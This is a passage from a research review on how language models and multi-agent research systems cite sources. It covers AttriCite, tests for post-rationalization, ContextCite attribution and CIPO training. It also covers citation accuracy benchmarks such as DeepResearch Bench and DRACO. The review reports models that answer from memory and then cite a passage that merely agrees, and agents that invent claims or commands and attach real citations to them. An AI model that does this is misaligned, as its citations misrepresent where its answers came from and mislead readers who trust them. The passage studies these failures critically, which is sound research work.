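The methods so far mostly start with passages that search software has already chosen. In *AttriCite*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do the searching as well. They took sentences from recent computer science papers, hid the citation in each, and asked the model to find the missing paper in Semantic Scholar. The model can search, inspect results and request more context, but has only five actions. It must choose a paper it has found, so it cannot invent one.

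The model, Qwen3-4B, made eight attempts at each of 350 training passages. An attempt earned 1 point if it ended with the paper the author had cited and 0 otherwise, and training made successful attempts more likely. The researchers then tested the model on 299 passages from papers published in 2025.

| Model | Found the author's paper |
|---|---|
| First result of a simple keyword search | 35.5% |
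| Qwen3-4B before training | 49.4% |
| AttriCite (Qwen3-4B after training) | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% |

Most of the 10.4-point gain in accuracy came from better searching, which alone would have raised accuracy by about 8 points. The right paper appeared in the search results 68.1% of the time after training, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%.

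The test is easier than real research because Choi and colleagues kept only passages for which a simple query returned the right paper in the first 20 results. This excludes obscure sources that take an inventive search to find.

Matching the author's choice is only a proxy for finding a source that supports the claim. Suppose an author writes that morvatide reduces hospital admissions and cites a review article. A model that finds the original trial has arguably found a better source, but it scores zero. If the author cited a paper that does not support the sentence, a model that cites the same paper still earns a point. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a system would still have to check whether the paper supports the claim.

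### Unfamiliar subjects

Models often do well on questions like those they trained on, so several of these studies also tested them on unfamiliar ones. Aly and colleagues trained on one of ALCE's question sets and tested on another. Huang and colleagues tested on ExpertQA, whose questions require specialist knowledge, and Choi and colleagues used passages from medical imaging and cancer genomics.

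| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | ALCE | ExpertQA | Sentences with support | 51.3% | 66.1% |
| Aly and colleagues, MistralOrca-7B | ELI5 questions | Ambiguous factual questions | Citation F1 | 5.7 | 79.5 |
| Aly and colleagues, MistralOrca-7B | Ambiguous factual questions | ELI5 questions | Citation F1 | 10.4 | 57.3 |
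| Aly and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-chat | Ambiguous factual questions | ELI5 questions | Citation F1 | 24.4 | 36.5 |
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Computer science | Biomedicine | Author's paper found | 42.9% | 54.1% |

Training made the model better at citing support for its claims in every case. On ExpertQA, however, the claims were about 84% factual both before and after training.

The results also depended on how different the new questions were from the training questions. MistralOrca scored 81.5 on the ambiguous questions after training on them, and almost as high after training on ELI5. On ELI5, it scored 73.1 after training on ELI5 but only 57.3 after training on the ambiguous questions. The ambiguous questions draw on Wikipedia, while the ELI5 questions are more open and draw on a large, messy collection of web pages. Llama-2-7B-chat lost even more on ELI5 when trained on the ambiguous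 questions. It scored 36.5, slightly below the 38.2 it reached without fine-tuning, when its prompt included two example answers to ELI5 questions.

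## Whether the cited source shaped the answer, from 2024

Most citation fine-tuning methods reward models for choosing passages that support their claims. A model can earn that reward by answering from memory and then picking a passage that agrees. Wallat and colleagues named this post-rationalization and proposed two signs of a faithful citation that can be tested from outside the model. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant text to the input and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same.

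### Planted words

In 2024 Wallat and colleagues tested how irrelevant text affects Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it five Wikipedia passages with each question. Then they added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. A phrase of two or three words without context supports nothing, so a model that cites the altered passage for it is probably just matching words.

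When the researchers added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases. This rose to 57% for passages the model had marked as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The researchers found the original phrase in 63–70% of the new answers.

They conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. But they measured this rate for one model on one dataset, after planting words to attract a citation, so we can't infer from it how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

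In their 2026 reproduction with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Khan and Bhuyan added a control in which they planted no words. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without the planted words and 79–90% of the time with them, so the high rate after planting doesn't by itself show post-rationalization.

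The effect was present but smaller for passages the model had not cited. On a dataset of web pages, the model cited the planted passage for only 3% of claims, compared with the 9–15% mentioned earlier for Wikipedia-based questions. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its input.

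The model may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger both times, so this example shows a careless citation but doesn't show that the model answered from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions when it cites one that contains the words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

### How a model decides to cite

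van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an unrelated document. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite.

Copying the model's activity at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. That activity apparently recorded whether the same name had appeared in the document. By contrast, the activity at the answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation.

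The researchers also restored over 90% of missing citations by strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. They conclude that a model can produce the citation through a separate process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

This would explain why a few planted words can attract a citation. However, the unrelated documents were about other subjects, so the model could tell them from the relevant ones by matching names alone. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test. The researchers argue that input and output alone can't establish whether a citation is faithful, but their results cover only one small model and mostly questions about single facts.

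### Changing a fact in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer changes when a fact in the retrieved passages does. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

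When researchers changed the year of the first iPhone to 1967 in the passages given to Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. When they changed a date for the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered that the empire began in 1037, and cited two of the altered passages.

The share of claims from memory rose with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 1.2% with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, at 15.7%. The four larger models cited a passage for 89–100% of these claims, about as often as for claims that followed the passages.

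These rates depend on how the researchers edited the passages. At first they changed the text but not the titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also rose with the size of the date change, from 4.6% when the false year was two to five years from the true one to 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the 4.6% figure is probably a better guide to how often a model ignores a plausible source.

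Some answers repeated the planted information but also questioned it. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B output the planted year, 2029, with a warning that the dates seemed too high and might be an error. Similar warnings appeared in about a quarter of cases, and the researchers counted these answers as following the passages.

They also tried to detect the claims made from memory with four entailment models, which did no better than chance. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That explains ordinary use well, but it doesn't fit this experiment, because the edited passages no longer contained the remembered number. A good check of support should have detected the mismatch, so the result also shows that these entailment models are bad at detecting a changed date.

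### Removing parts of the input

Changing a number works only for claims that contain one, but software can test any claim by removing parts of the input and measuring how much less likely the answer becomes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind that works with any model whose probabilities are available.

ContextCite is a method for finding the text that led a model to make a statement, whether or not that text supports the statement.

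1. Software splits the input into sentences and removes a random selection of them.
2. The model calculates the probability, *p*, that it would write the same statement from what remains. The software converts this to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
3. It repeats this with other random selections, typically 32 to 256 times.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the converted probability from which sentences remain:

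log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence remains and 0 if it does not, and w₁ is that sentence's weight. A large positive weight means the sentence made the statement much more likely. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This also reduces the number of runs needed. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences.

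In tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, removing the sentences to which ContextCite gave the highest weights lowered the probability of the statement at least as much as removing sentences chosen by other methods, such as those closest in meaning to the statement. ContextCite can also find hidden instructions that an attacker has added to a web page. When such attacks succeeded, it ranked the instruction as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

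### Three passages and a reprint

Suppose a chatbot writes "Morvatide cut hospital admissions by 12%" with three passages in its input. Passage A is from the journal article, B is from a newspaper, and C gives the drug's price. With only three passages, software can try all eight combinations of including or omitting each one. The table shows the probability that the chatbot writes the sentence in three situations, followed by the weights from a simple linear fit (LASSO would shrink them slightly).

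| Passages that remain | Only A gives the result | B repeats A | The model remembers the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B and C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| **Weight of A** | 5.14 | 2.57 | 0 |
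| **Weight of B** | 0 | 2.57 | 0 |
| **Weight of C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probability of 0.90 is 2.20 in log-odds, and 0.05 is −2.94. When all combinations of passages count equally, a passage's weight is the average log-odds with the passage minus the average without it. If the probability is 0.90 whenever passage A is included and 0.05 whenever it is not, A's weight is 2.20 − (−2.94) = 5.14.

If B repeats A, removing only one of them changes nothing, because the other still gives the model the result. Testing one passage at a time would therefore make it look as if neither mattered. ContextCite avoids this by also trying combinations that leave out both. The average is then 2.20 with A and −0.37 without it, so A's weight is 2.20 + 0.37 = 2.57, and B's is the same.

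*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the same problem and contrasts removing one item at a time with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. The Shapley value averages what each passage contributes over every order in which the passages could be added. In this example, A contributes 5.14 if it is added before B and nothing if it is added after, so its average is again 2.57. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses the rule to divide the value of a summary among its sources.

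Giving the two passages equal credit is fair, but it is misleading as a prediction of what happens when one is removed. A linear model can't represent the fact that either passage is enough on its own, so in this example it predicts that removing A will lower the probability from 0.97 to 0.71, when it actually falls only to 0.90.

Real documents commonly repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of long documents with charts and images, found a second copy of the relevant fact for 30 of 145 annotated questions about single pages. A removal method that discards ambiguous cases kept 68% of the questions without a second copy but only 37% of those with one, so it mostly avoided the problem by leaving out questions about repeated facts.

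The last column of the table is harder to interpret, because its weights could all be zero for two reasons. The model may have answered from memory, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues would conclude, or it may have read the result in passage A but been able to remember it anyway. In the second case, the model's memory acts like another copy of the passage, one that software can't remove.

Abbas and colleagues tried to use ContextCite to tell whether a claim came from memory or followed the passages. Given a random claim of each kind, it ranked the two correctly 50.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ContextCite was not designed for this, and they suggest that it measures how much a passage contributes to a claim's probability rather than where the claim came from.

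The paper's own detector compares the model's certainty about the disputed number with and without the passages. It did better, ranking about 79% of pairs correctly on average, but at least 55% of the claims it flagged were false alarms. Detection is difficult because a model that can recall a fact may still take its answer from the passage. Of 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages, 191 still followed the edited passage.

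### Papers behind a research idea

The sources of a research idea are even harder to identify, because an idea may combine several papers without repeating any of them. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, gave models the titles and abstracts of eight papers and asked for an idea in four parts: motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. They then removed one paper at a time and scored each paper by how much removing it changed the model's predictions as the model reread the same idea.

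In 79.3% of ideas, one or two papers accounted for the highest scores in all four parts. The rank correlation between the scores and human ratings of the papers' contributions was a modest 0.454, but the human raters' correlation with each other was only 0.360. Raters can see which papers an idea resembles but not which ones the model used, so even perfect agreement with them would not prove that the scores measure influence.

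The researchers also asked the models which papers they had used. The models' lists included the highest-scoring paper for 77.6% of the parts. When the researchers swapped in the list for another idea from the same eight papers, the figure was still 53.0%, so much of the agreement came from papers that the models listed for many ideas.

Some disagreements suggest that the model's list was wrong. GLM-4 proposed a method based on "Indra representations" but did not list the paper that describes them, although that paper had 82.7% of the total score. It instead listed three papers on image generation and visual reasoning that together had 10.3%. Other disagreements mean little, as when Nemotron 3 listed a paper with 36.6% of the score but left out one with 36.7%.

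The scores also depended on the order of the papers. Even after the researchers shuffled them, whichever paper came first received 22–35% of the total, depending on the model, when an equal share would be 12.5%. Models may rely more on whatever they read first, but then a high score is weak evidence of what the paper contributed. Removing one paper at a time also underrates papers that repeat each other, as in the reprint example.

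### Rewarding the use of evidence

A search agent can form an answer from memory and search only to confirm it. Training that rewards only correct answers does not discourage this. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) presents CIPO, a training method that rewards an agent when the evidence it finds affects what it does next.

After each search, the agent writes some reasoning and another search query. CIPO calculates the probability of this next step twice, once normally and once with the new search results hidden from the model:

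reward = [log P(next step | results visible) − log P(next step | results hidden)] / number of tokens in the step

Suppose an agent reads that morvatide helped only patients under 60, then searches for the drug's effects in older patients. If the search's tokens have an average log-probability of −1.2 with the article visible and −2.0 with it hidden, the reward is 0.8. If the agent would have run the same search without reading the article, the reward is close to zero. The calculation resembles SelfCite's training reward, but it scores search steps instead of citations. CIPO combines it with a reward for the correct final answer.

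The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each reward separately and with both together. They then checked whether the model's reasoning relied on evidence that supported the answer or on irrelevant evidence. The answer score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Reward | Relied on supporting evidence | Relied on irrelevant evidence | Average answer score |
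|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| Use of evidence only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

Rewarding only the use of evidence also made the agent rely more on irrelevant pages, because it earns a reward for any page that influences its next step. Adding the reward for correct answers fixed this.

The researchers also compared CIPO with IGPO, an earlier method that rewards steps towards the correct answer. GPT-5.5 judged that the evidence drove the reasoning in 41.9% of cases with CIPO and 29.9% with IGPO. By this measure, even with CIPO, the agent relied mainly on memory more than half the time. But the judge could see only what the agent wrote, and an agent can discuss a page at length after it has settled on an answer.

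CIPO may also underrate some useful evidence because it hides only the latest search results. If an earlier search found the same fact, the agent can still read it there, and the reward will be small. Because the agents give short answers without citations, the results also don't show whether CIPO makes citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan suggest a more direct approach, penalising a model during training whenever its citation moves to a passage with planted words, but they have not tried it.

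### Who needs a faithful citation

A reader who opens the link and checks the claim needs only for the source to support it. If the journal article reports that morvatide cut admissions by 12%, the reader can rely on the article whether or not the model used it. Faithfulness also doesn't protect against a bad source. The model that dated the iPhone to 1967 used the passages as intended, and a reader would have been better off if it had answered from memory.

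To predict how a system will behave when its sources change, someone needs to know whether the cited source shaped the answer, as well as whether it supports it. Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that answers from the hospital's guidelines, and the hospital lowers the recommended dose of morvatide from 10 mg to 5 mg. A chatbot that relies on the guideline will change its answer, but one that has memorised the old dose may keep recommending 10 mg while citing the new guideline. Before the change, both would have given the same answer with the same citation and passed any test of whether the source supported the answer.

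The hospital would learn more by changing the dose in a test copy of the guideline and asking again, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates, than by removing the guideline. If it removed the guideline, the answer might stay the same only because another document repeats the dose. The change should be realistic, since a model may reject an absurd dose but accept a plausible one. The hospital should also repeat the test with many facts. Qwen2.5-7B followed the passages about 95% of the time when the false date was close to the true one, so a single test would probably have missed the exceptions.

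## Research agents that cite many pages, from 2025

The hospital's chatbot answers from a few guidelines, so staff can edit one and see whether the answer changes. That test is much harder to run on a research agent, which makes dozens of searches and writes a long report citing many pages. In tests for *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark made by the search company Perplexity, the company's own research agent processed an average of about 780,000 input tokens to produce 8,800 output tokens.

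### Searcher, researcher and orchestrator

One model can do all of this work, but many systems divide it among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles that open-source systems share. A searcher finds pages and shortens them to extracts or summaries. A researcher turns these into notes with citations. An orchestrator combines the notes into the final report, working mostly from what the other agents wrote rather than from the pages.

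Different models often fill these roles, with the cheaper ones doing most of the reading. In Nvidia's AI-Q, GPT-5.2 is the orchestrator, and a small open model, Nemotron Nano 30B, writes the researchers' notes. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano as the searcher, GPT-5 mini as the researcher and GPT-5 as the orchestrator. GPT-5 mini is also its "reporter", which drafts the report one chapter at a time.

Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it along. Here each message consists of a claim and its citation, and an agent can damage either. The researchers distinguish four errors, and the table shows how each could happen to claims about morvatide.

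| Error | What the agent receives | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "Morvatide cut hospital admissions by 12%", citing the journal article | "Morvatide cut deaths by 12%", citing the article |
| Uncited input reliance | "Patients tolerate morvatide well", with no citation | The same claim, citing the article |
| Uncited output | "Morvatide cut hospital admissions by 12%", citing the article | The same claim, with no citation |
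| Insufficient citations | The fall in admissions, citing the article, and the drug's price, citing a newspaper | Both facts in one sentence, citing only the article |

Only the first error changes the claim. In the last two, the system has read a page that supports the claim, but the reader can't find it from the citations.

Agents later in the pipeline can also pass on an error without adding one of their own. In one AI-Q report, the search service's summary included a plan to put data from a new US Space Force office into joint databases. None of the retrieved pages mentioned such a plan. The researcher agent repeated the claim and attached the links that came with the summary. The orchestrator condensed the researcher's note accurately and kept the links, so the invented plan reached the reader with citations to real articles.

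Condensing text can make a fabrication harder to spot. Another AI-Q researcher made up a procedure for scheduling changes to a Google Cloud system, including commands, and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator dropped the commands and kept a vague sentence about scheduling with the same citation. A reader who knew the software might have noticed a false command, but the vague sentence gives them much less to check.

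Some errors arise before an agent writes any notes. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe agents that rely on the short previews in search results without opening the pages. Others fill gaps from memory when the report's outline requires information the search did not find. When sources conflict, agents may favour the one they saw first. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a similar finding from the DeepHalluBench benchmark, that agents favoured evidence they saw early or repeatedly. An agent that searches widely will find the same press release many times, so this habit could lead it to give reprints too much weight.

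### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues, whose scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 appeared at the start, evaluated the citations in the finished reports that readers see. They gave all 14 models web search and instructions on citation format, and used software to pair the sentences in each report with their links. The table shows the results for the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

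| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
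| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Every model's links worked at least 94% of the time, but the share of citations whose pages supported the claims ranged from 39% to 77%. Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5. The three open models in the study produced a cited report for only 17–40% of the questions.

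The paper reports using 130 questions, but some of its success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, cannot come from 130 attempts. They fit 30 attempts, or a multiple of 30, so some of the gaps between models may depend on a fairly small number of reports.

Onweller and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models cited the most but had less support for their claims than the best Claude models. They suspected that models are more likely to mix up passages when they combine more of them. But models from different companies differ in many other ways, so they tested the idea by changing how much the same model could search.

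### More searching, less support

They varied the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the share of claims that were supported at each limit.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

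At every depth, more than 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages, so the agents kept finding suitable pages but supported fewer of their claims with them. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 between 10 and 100, and 20 between 100 and 150. Opus 4.6 declined more steadily.

Both models' scores fell at five of the six steps, which is decent evidence that support declined. The size of the decline is much less certain, because the paper does not give the number of citations behind each figure. The smallest samples that could produce the reported percentages are 14 citations for GPT-5.4 at 2 calls, and between 5 and 49 for Opus 4.6, depending on the depth. The real numbers could be multiples of these. If the samples were this small, Opus 4.6's 80% at 2 calls means four citations out of five, and each row may describe only one or a few reports.

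The scores also depend on which sentences the software assigns to each citation. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. Suppose an agent writes:

"Heart failure is a common reason for hospital admission. Doctors usually treat it with several drugs. Morvatide is the newest. In a trial, it cut admissions by 12% [link]."

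If the linked article covers only the trial result, one claim counts as supported and three as unsupported, for a score of 25%. An agent that searches more may write longer passages with a single link at the end. Its score would then fall even if it used its sources just as accurately. The paper does not report how many sentences each link covered at each depth, so this explanation remains possible.

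The rule is defensible, because many readers would also assume the link covers the whole passage. But the software also tests each link separately, so a sentence that needs two pages to support it can fail both tests. Agents that read more pages probably write more such sentences.

A single judge model graded support throughout. The researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments, but they do not report how often it agreed with people. If the judge was too strict by the same amount everywhere, it would lower all the scores without creating a trend. An overly strict judge could create a trend, however, if deeper searches led to more detailed claims, which are harder to verify.

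The share of supported claims can also fall while their number rises. The smallest samples that fit GPT-5.4's scores are 11 supported claims out of 14 at 2 calls and 58 out of 135 at 30 calls. If those are the real counts, the longer search produced about five times as many supported claims, but also raised the number of unsupported ones from 3 to 77.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that more searching did not make these two models' citations more reliable. It's weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation that the models had too much information to combine accurately.

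### Why an earlier benchmark gave higher scores

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, reported much better citations a year earlier. Their benchmark has 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, written by experts in 22 fields. To score citations, a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each linked statement from a report. If several statements with the same link express the same fact, it keeps only one. It then checks whether the text of the linked page supports each remaining statement.

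citation accuracy = distinct cited statements with support / all distinct cited statements

The benchmark averages this over the tasks, and a report with no citations scores zero. It also counts the supported statements in each report. The table gives some results from April and May 2025.

| System | Citation accuracy | Supported statements per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |
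| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 87.8% | 4.4 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4% | 8.4 |

These scores don't show that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026, because part of the gap comes from what the two studies counted. Under this method, the passage about heart failure would probably yield one cited statement, about the trial, and score 100% instead of 25%. The studies also used different models. Their questions probably explain less of the gap, because Onweller and colleagues took some of theirs from this benchmark.

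Judging errors are unlikely to explain the high scores. On a sample of 100 pairs of statements and links, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people on 96% of the pairs they considered supported and 92% of the pairs they considered unsupported. Correcting for these error rates would raise OpenAI's score from 78.0% to 79.5%. The method can also produce low scores, as it did for Sonar Reasoning Pro.

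The main weakness of citation accuracy is that it ignores claims without a citation. If a report makes 100 claims that need a source but cites sources for only ten, nine of them correctly, its citation accuracy is 90%, but only 9% of its claims have support. Counting supported statements helps reveal this problem. GPT-4.1 had higher citation accuracy than Gemini's research agent but produced about four supported statements per report, compared with the agent's 111.

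Some agents hardly cite at all. *DREAM* (2026), another evaluation of research agents, tested the open-source agent Smolagents with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent's reports scored 58.2 for factuality but 4.8 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely linked claims to sources. Tongyi Deep Research scored 1.0 for citation integrity for the same reason.

### Scores for newer agents

*DRACO* measures whether an agent cites the right kind of source. Its 100 tasks come from requests that Perplexity's users made in September and October 2025. Experts wrote roughly 39 criteria for each task. About five of these concern citations, and they mostly reward links to primary documents, so an agent that supports every claim with news stories could do badly on them.

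Perplexity's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had the best citation score, at 64.6%. The same model with Anthropic's search tool scored 56.2%. The gap was wider with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 62.5% in Perplexity's agent and 42.1% with Anthropic's tool. This suggests that the software around a model matters a lot for finding primary sources. Google's research agent scored 51.5%, and OpenAI's, running on the older o3 model, scored 45.8%.

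Perplexity built the benchmark and came first on it, which is a reason for caution. But it chose requests that had disappointed its own users, and sent tasks back for revision when its agent scored above 90%. Scores also varied widely with the judge. Perplexity's best agent scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems kept the same order under all three judges, but Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 agent changed places.

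*CompareDR*, published in November 2026, tested more recent systems on 40 tasks. These are its scores for evidence, out of 100.

| System | Evidence score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 86.1 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 83.6 |
| Kimi Researcher (Kimi K3) | 76.6 |
| Claude Research (Claude Opus 5) | 69.6 |
| MiniMax Agent (MiniMax M3) | 60.9 |
| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 59.1 |
| DuMate Deep Research | 50.2 |
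| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 46.1 |
| Qwen Deep Research (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 39.6 |

The evidence score combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the report, and the evaluator checks only claims that could affect its verdict, so a score of 86 does not mean that 86% of the claims have support. The evaluator also matched human judgment less well on evidence than on anything else. When it compared two reports, it agreed with a human reviewer about which had better evidence, or whether they tied, in only 59% of cases. Some of the researchers work for Meituan, which makes LongCat.

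The evaluator correctly predicted which report the reviewer preferred overall in 69 of 80 cases, with or without the source checks. The reviewer apparently cared more about other qualities, such as the analysis, so training an agent to please readers may do little to improve its citations.

Neither benchmark reports the share of claims with support, so they can't show whether agents have improved on the 39–77% that Onweller and colleagues measured.

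### Where the errors start

Developers cannot tell from a finished report's score which agent to fix, so Hirsch and colleagues tested each agent against its own input. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, first looks for passages in the input that support a sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination. Otherwise the judge checks again using only the passages that have citations, then a third time using only those whose citations the agent carried over. The first check that fails identifies the error.

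They applied this to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. TrajectoryKit uses the small open model gpt-oss-20b for every role. The table gives the share of sampled sentences or extracts with an error, based on 20 research questions.

| What the agent produced | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
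| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made few errors when they handled one page at a time and many more when they combined pages. This fits the idea that agents lose track of which page each claim came from, though the agents in the table also used different models. The model clearly matters, since TrajectoryKit's summaries of single pages had far more errors than MS-Agent's on the same task.

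The type of error also differed. Hallucinations made up 79% of the errors by AI-Q's researcher but only 31% of those by its orchestrator, a much stronger model. The orchestrator mostly got the facts right but left out the citations. In one case, it paraphrased a note about Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to shareholders and omitted the link to the letter. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

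To find out which errors reached the reader, the researchers started with unsupported sentences in the final reports and worked backwards. They tested the orchestrator first. If it had made an error, they blamed it and stopped. If not, they followed the supporting passages to the agent that wrote them and tested that one. They blamed the orchestrator for 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and 100% in TrajectoryKit's.

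Stopping the trace at the first error overstates the orchestrator's share of the errors. Suppose a researcher invents the claim that morvatide cut deaths, and the orchestrator repeats it without the citation. The trace attributes the error to the orchestrator because the citation is missing, and stops before it reaches the researcher. A perfect orchestrator would therefore probably remove fewer than 84.7% of AI-Q's errors.

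The judge is also imperfect. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. That is enough agreement to show broad patterns, such as the gap between AI-Q's extracts and its notes, but not small differences. The researchers did not repeat this check on the other two systems.

Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to its own internal notes, which readers can't open. Systems with citations this poor can rank highly on DeepResearch Bench partly because its main score measures the quality of the report, and software removes the citations before the judge reads the report.

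### Two small changes

Based on these findings, Hirsch and colleagues made two changes to AI-Q and tested each separately on 50 questions. AI-Q's researchers normally give the orchestrator a note followed by extracts from the pages it cites. The first change removed the note and kept the extracts, which had far fewer errors than the note. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation.

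| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without making the reports noticeably worse. But the standard errors on recall are three to four points, so the gain could be due to chance. A question-by-question comparison might have settled this, since all three versions answered the same questions, but the paper does not report one. The gain in precision from using extracts is somewhat more convincing.

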